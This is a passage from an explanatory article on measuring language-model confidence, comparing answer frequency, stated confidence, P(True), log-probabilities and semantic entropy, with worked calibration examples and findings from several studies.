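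The measured pull can also replace 1/4 in the classical correction for guessing. If a model answers 80% of trials correctly, the formula with a uniform baseline of 25% gives an estimate that the model uses knowledge on (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73%, of trials. With a pull of 55%, the estimate falls to (0.80 − 0.55)/0.45, or 56%. The second estimate assumes that the model follows the measured pull whenever it lacks knowledge, which may be wrong.

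The same test applies to repeated wrong answers. If a model chooses C on 97% of trials with the question and 96% without it, there is little evidence that misunderstanding the question caused the error. This test would distinguish the two kinds of repeated error that GPT-4o made in Bradley's experiment.

The test fails when the model nearly always chooses the correct option even without the question. A model that does so on 99% of question-free trials has an 82% chance of choosing it 20 times out of 20, so even a perfect score over 20 trials couldn't show that it used the question. The tester would need new wrong options that the model chooses about as often as the correct one when the question is removed.

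#### Pull can contain knowledge

A measured baseline can also be too strict, because an option may attract a model through partial knowledge. If a question asks which number is prime and the options are 21, 27, 29 and 33, a model shown only the options might choose 29 because it is the only prime. The procedure would subtract that choice as pull, although it depends on the knowledge that the question tests. Cavalin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models answered many questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers looked for memorisation but could not fully explain the result.

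The baseline can also be too easy to beat. A model may choose an option because the option repeats an unusual word from the question. That shortcut disappears when the tester removes the question, so the model would beat the baseline in normal trials without understanding the subject.

Asking a different question about the same options, such as which of the four numbers above is divisible by seven, helps with the first problem. If the model chooses 29 for the first question and 21 for the second, each on nearly every trial, a fixed bias toward one option can't explain both answers.

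## Answer frequency compared with other measures of confidence

Researchers have several ways to measure a model's confidence besides answer frequency, and the results often differ from the answer frequency. If a model answers B in nine trials out of ten, saying that it is about 90% sure of B is a stronger claim than saying that it isn't guessing, because the stronger claim treats answer frequency as a measure of confidence.

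### The alternatives

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates the main methods with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. If a model answers David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, a researcher using answer frequency would infer a confidence of about 95%. To get a *stated confidence*, the researcher asks the model how sure it is and records the percentage it writes.

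*P(True)* uses the model's probabilities instead. The tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If these are 60% and 20%, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 75%.

*Token log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to its answer while writing it. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so some researchers use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) does. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 98% has a total probability of 49% but a geometric mean of 70%.

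When a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, the letter's token probability matches its frequency over repeated trials at temperature 1. The two can differ widely when the model reasons first. Suppose the reasoning leads to B on 60% of trials and to C on 40%, and the model then writes that letter with a probability of 99%. The answers split 60–40 across trials, but the token probability makes the model look nearly certain on every trial.

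Free-text answers also need to be grouped by meaning, because a model can express one meaning in many ways. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example. Under one prompt, "urgent review" has a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" has 15%. Under an equivalent prompt, they have 20% and 40%. The most likely phrase changes, but the combined probability of an urgent answer is 60% both times.

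*Semantic entropy*, one of the error detectors that Tan and colleagues tested, avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning. As *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the usual method relies on a separate model that judges whether one answer implies another. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c.

If 95 of 100 answers name Fincher and five name one other director, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three groups.

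### Checking calibration

A confidence measure is *calibrated* if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. *Discrimination* means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that assigns 79% confidence to every answer and is right 79% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help identify the wrong answers.

To check whether answer frequencies are well calibrated, a tester groups questions by how often the trials agree and counts how often the most common answer is right in each group. The table shows invented results for 100 four-option questions with ten trials each.

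| Trials giving the modal answer | Questions | Average agreement | Modal answer right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 100% | 85% | 15 points |
| 7–9 | 30 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5–6 | 20 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 3–4 | 10 | 38% | 30% | 8 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. In this example, it is 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 8, or 14.8 points. Agreement discriminates fairly well, since accuracy rises with it, but it overstates accuracy at every level.

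Some of the gap can come from using the same trials to find the modal answer and to measure how often it occurs. A uniform guesser on four options has an average agreement of 42% over ten trials but is right only 25% of the time, so it appears overconfident by 17 points. Over 100 trials, its average agreement falls to about 30% and the gap to about five points. A tester can remove this bias by using half of the trials to find the modal answer and the other half to measure how often it recurs.

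Comparisons between confidence measures also become more stable with more trials. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared results from smaller samples with those from 200 answers per question, and found that the measures' scores and rankings were mostly stable by 100 answers.

This bias explains little of the miscalibration that Ding found on GPQA Diamond over 50 trials per question. GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89% and its accuracy was 48%, a calibration error of 41 points. For GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, the error was 22 points.

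### When frequency matches accuracy

Answer frequency has done much better on other questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark consists of 4,326 short factual questions without answer options. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. The models' stated confidence also rose with accuracy, but it was consistently higher than their accuracy.

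Two features of the test could have affected these results in opposite directions. The researchers grouped answers by matching their text, so different phrasings of one answer could be counted separately, making a model look less confident. They also kept only questions on which at least one of four answers from earlier OpenAI models was wrong, which lowers the accuracy of similar models and makes them look more overconfident.

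*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why answer frequencies can match accuracy. A *base model*, trained only to predict text, is penalized whenever its probabilities are wrong. If its most common answer has a 70% probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability would improve its predictions. Training should remove such errors if they are easy to correct.

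To make that correction, the model must be able to predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing. This is plausible for a short factual reply, but less so when the answer depends on a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated for short replies, but not necessarily for answers that follow written reasoning. They also saw no guarantee of calibration in models trained further for other goals.

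Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four datasets with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, sampling answers at temperature 1 and grouping them by meaning. Only base models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. The mathematical argument is incomplete because they proved one step in full but only weaker versions of two others. It also allows for exceptions such as o1-preview, which had further training and reasoned before answering.

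### Which measure best identifies right answers?

Ding compared three measures on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Stated confidence was the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100, and P(True) applied to the model's most frequent answer.

| Measure | Questions covered | Rank correlation with correctness (95% interval) | Average error when answering the most confident first | Calibration error |
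|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average rank of the measures | 50 | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The fourth column averages the running error rate as questions are answered from most to least confident, so lower is better. No measure is clearly best. Stated confidence has the lowest average, but the script could read a stated confidence for only 39 questions, which Ding calls a favourable subset. Agreement has the highest correlation, but its lead over P(True) is less than half the margin of error on either figure.

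The combined measure's low calibration error is probably less impressive than it looks. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, they average about 0.5 regardless of the model's accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini answered about half of the GPQA questions correctly in Ding's main audit, so the combined measure's average would roughly match the model's accuracy by coincidence.

On 50 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the script could extract the model's stated confidence for only three. Those ratings were nearly constant, averaging 92%, although the model got most of the problems wrong.

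Stated confidence did far better than answer frequency in a small study of easier questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples.

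Agreement scored poorly for the first model mostly because the model repeated its errors. All three extra samples agreed with four of its nine wrong answers. A right answer can at best tie with those four, so the AUROC could not exceed 5/9 + (4/9)/2, or 0.78. The first model made only nine errors and the other only eight, so a few different answers could have changed the scores considerably.

Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they kept the answers fixed and switched between equivalent prompts, the ratings changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. These changes reversed 4% to 9% of decisions under a rule that accepted answers with stated confidence above 80%.

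### Can confidence improve a majority vote?

Althoubi also tested weighted votes, which give some samples more influence than others, such as those with a higher log-probability. None of the 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five tests significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple testing. Even without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

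Weighting votes by confidence rarely changes the winner. If six samples give B and two give C, C wins only if its samples average more than three times the weight of the B samples. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could have raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The experiment did not test other uses of confidence, such as discarding low-confidence samples before the vote.

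Althoubi also fitted a formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a higher answer log-probability raised the predicted chance that the answer was right with reasoning off (weight +0.129) and lowered it with reasoning on (−0.176). Althoubi suggests that after reasoning, the log-probability measures how firmly the reasoning has fixed the answer, which may be a bad sign if the reasoning is wrong.

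The reversal did not occur in the 32-billion-parameter model, where the weight on log-probability was negative with reasoning off (−0.080) and on (−0.379). A negative weight means that a higher log-probability lowered an answer's score when agreement and the other four signals in the formula were held fixed, so log-probability alone could still have a positive relationship with correctness.

Althoubi measured entropy in two ways, with very different results. The entropy of the eight final answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for each model. The entropy of the token probabilities at the answer had an AUROC that ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 for a single model, depending on the test. Repeated answers can show that different lines of reasoning reach different conclusions, but the probabilities at the end of one line of reasoning may not.

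Multiple choice also limits how well any of these measures can do, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Under the know-or-guess assumption of the classical correction, Althoubi calculates the highest possible AUROC for a model that knows a share K of the answers and has accuracy a on a test with chance rate c as

K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Google's Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options, it knew 18% of the answers, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. The highest agreement score it could get would then be 0.735, so its actual score of 0.605 is not as poor as it seems. Partial knowledge would raise that maximum, because a model that has ruled out two options is more likely to be right than one that has ruled out none.

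### What stated confidence measures

The confidence percentages that models write tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect.

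Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to isolate the effect of difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can vary the difficulty without changing the subject.

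For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the six others. The reasoning models also gave multiples of 5% less often, in 61% of cases compared with 91% for the others.

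The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer work also finds that more accurate models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a calibrated random guesser would. On four-option questions, a random guesser who always states 25% would score 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 100% would score 0.30.

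Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that these percentages track how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. In the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

Across two tests and four models without reasoning, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings on a labelled scale and 0.20 for numerical ratings, but only 0.02 for log-probability. Log-probability was better at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of rating.

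This gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence contains something unrelated to correctness. If a model withholds answers it rates below some threshold, its ratings will predict its decisions very well even if they reflect only evidence about the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that log-probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance.

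### Koriat's model of human confidence

Koriat (2012) drew a similar distinction for human confidence in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*. In this model, a person facing a two-option question brings to mind a small sample of considerations, each favouring one option. The person chooses the option with more support, and is more confident when more of the considerations agree. Confidence would therefore predict whether the person would make the same choice again, although the person takes it to be the chance of being right.

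Suppose 70% of the considerations a person might think of favour option A, and the person samples seven. Most of the seven will favour A in 87% of samples, and at least six will favour A in 33%. At least six will favour B in only 0.4%. People should therefore be more confident when they give their usual answer than when they give the other one.

Koriat tested this by asking three students to match the same 84 pairs of foreign words with their English meanings on 20 occasions. All three were more confident when they gave their usual answer, by 2 to 6 percentage points on average. They were also more confident on questions where they gave the same answer more often, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.79. This is a very small sample, but studies of social beliefs, attitudes and visual judgments, with five to seven repetitions, found the same pattern.

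The theory implies that confidence should be misleading when the usual answer is wrong. Koriat found this when 41 people answered general-knowledge questions. Confidence and correctness had a correlation of 0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most got wrong, so on the second group people tended to be surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. In the visual tasks, Koriat found the same reversal when he sorted questions by each person's own usual answer.

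A language model's answer frequencies can mislead. If a model answers C eight times and the correct option, B, twice, its frequencies favor the wrong answer four to one. Frequency is a useful guide to correctness on a whole test only if questions like this are uncommon.

The resemblance is weaker when there are many possible answers. Koriat's theory covers questions with two options, where all wrong answers must be the same. On AIME, where wrong answers can differ from each other, agreement predicted correctness better than on GPQA, even though the models got fewer AIME problems right.

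Models' own judgments of their consistency may also be poor. Bartsch (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested OpenAI models on number sequences with more than one valid continuation. Average consistency was between 67% and 82%, and the models both overestimated and underestimated how consistent they were. Those models are old, and the task has no single right answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's stated percentage predicts how often it will give the same answer.

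Asking a model to reconsider differs from running a new trial because the model sees its earlier answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that models were more often right when they kept their answer after being asked to think again. But the second answers were often less accurate overall than the first, so the request could cause a model to abandon a correct answer.

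### Belief or sampling?

Answer frequency is easiest to justify as a measure of belief for base models. They learn to match the probabilities in their training text, and on short factual questions their answer frequencies are close to their accuracy. Frequency also measures what a model does, so it doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty.

Answer frequency is difficult to treat as a measure of confidence because it depends on temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most common answer more often, but it would be odd to call this greater confidence, since the model's scores for the tokens are unchanged. Temperature 1 is easier to justify than other settings because it uses the probabilities the model learned, but this argument weakens once further training has changed them.

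Reinforcement learning, a common form of further training, often rewards a model only for right answers. Suppose the model's information gives B a 60% chance of being correct and C a 40% chance. Choosing them in those proportions would be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but always choosing B would be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours answering B every time, even though the evidence still gives B only a 60% chance. A person taking an exam who thought B was 60% likely would do the same.

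Experiments suggest that further training can weaken the link between how often a model gives an answer and how likely that answer is to be correct. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, and that adding a scoring rule for stated confidence to the reward improved calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy. In principle, a model trained this way could answer B every time and correctly state 60% confidence, so its stated confidence would be more informative than its answer frequency.

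Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but find the current evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models do have degrees of confidence, the methods for measuring them could be unreliable. Answer frequency can be useful either way, because it estimates how likely a model is to repeat an answer under the same conditions. If a model was trained to give its best answer, divided answers at temperature 1 are good evidence that it has not settled on one, but unanimous answers could reflect anything from a slight preference to near certainty.
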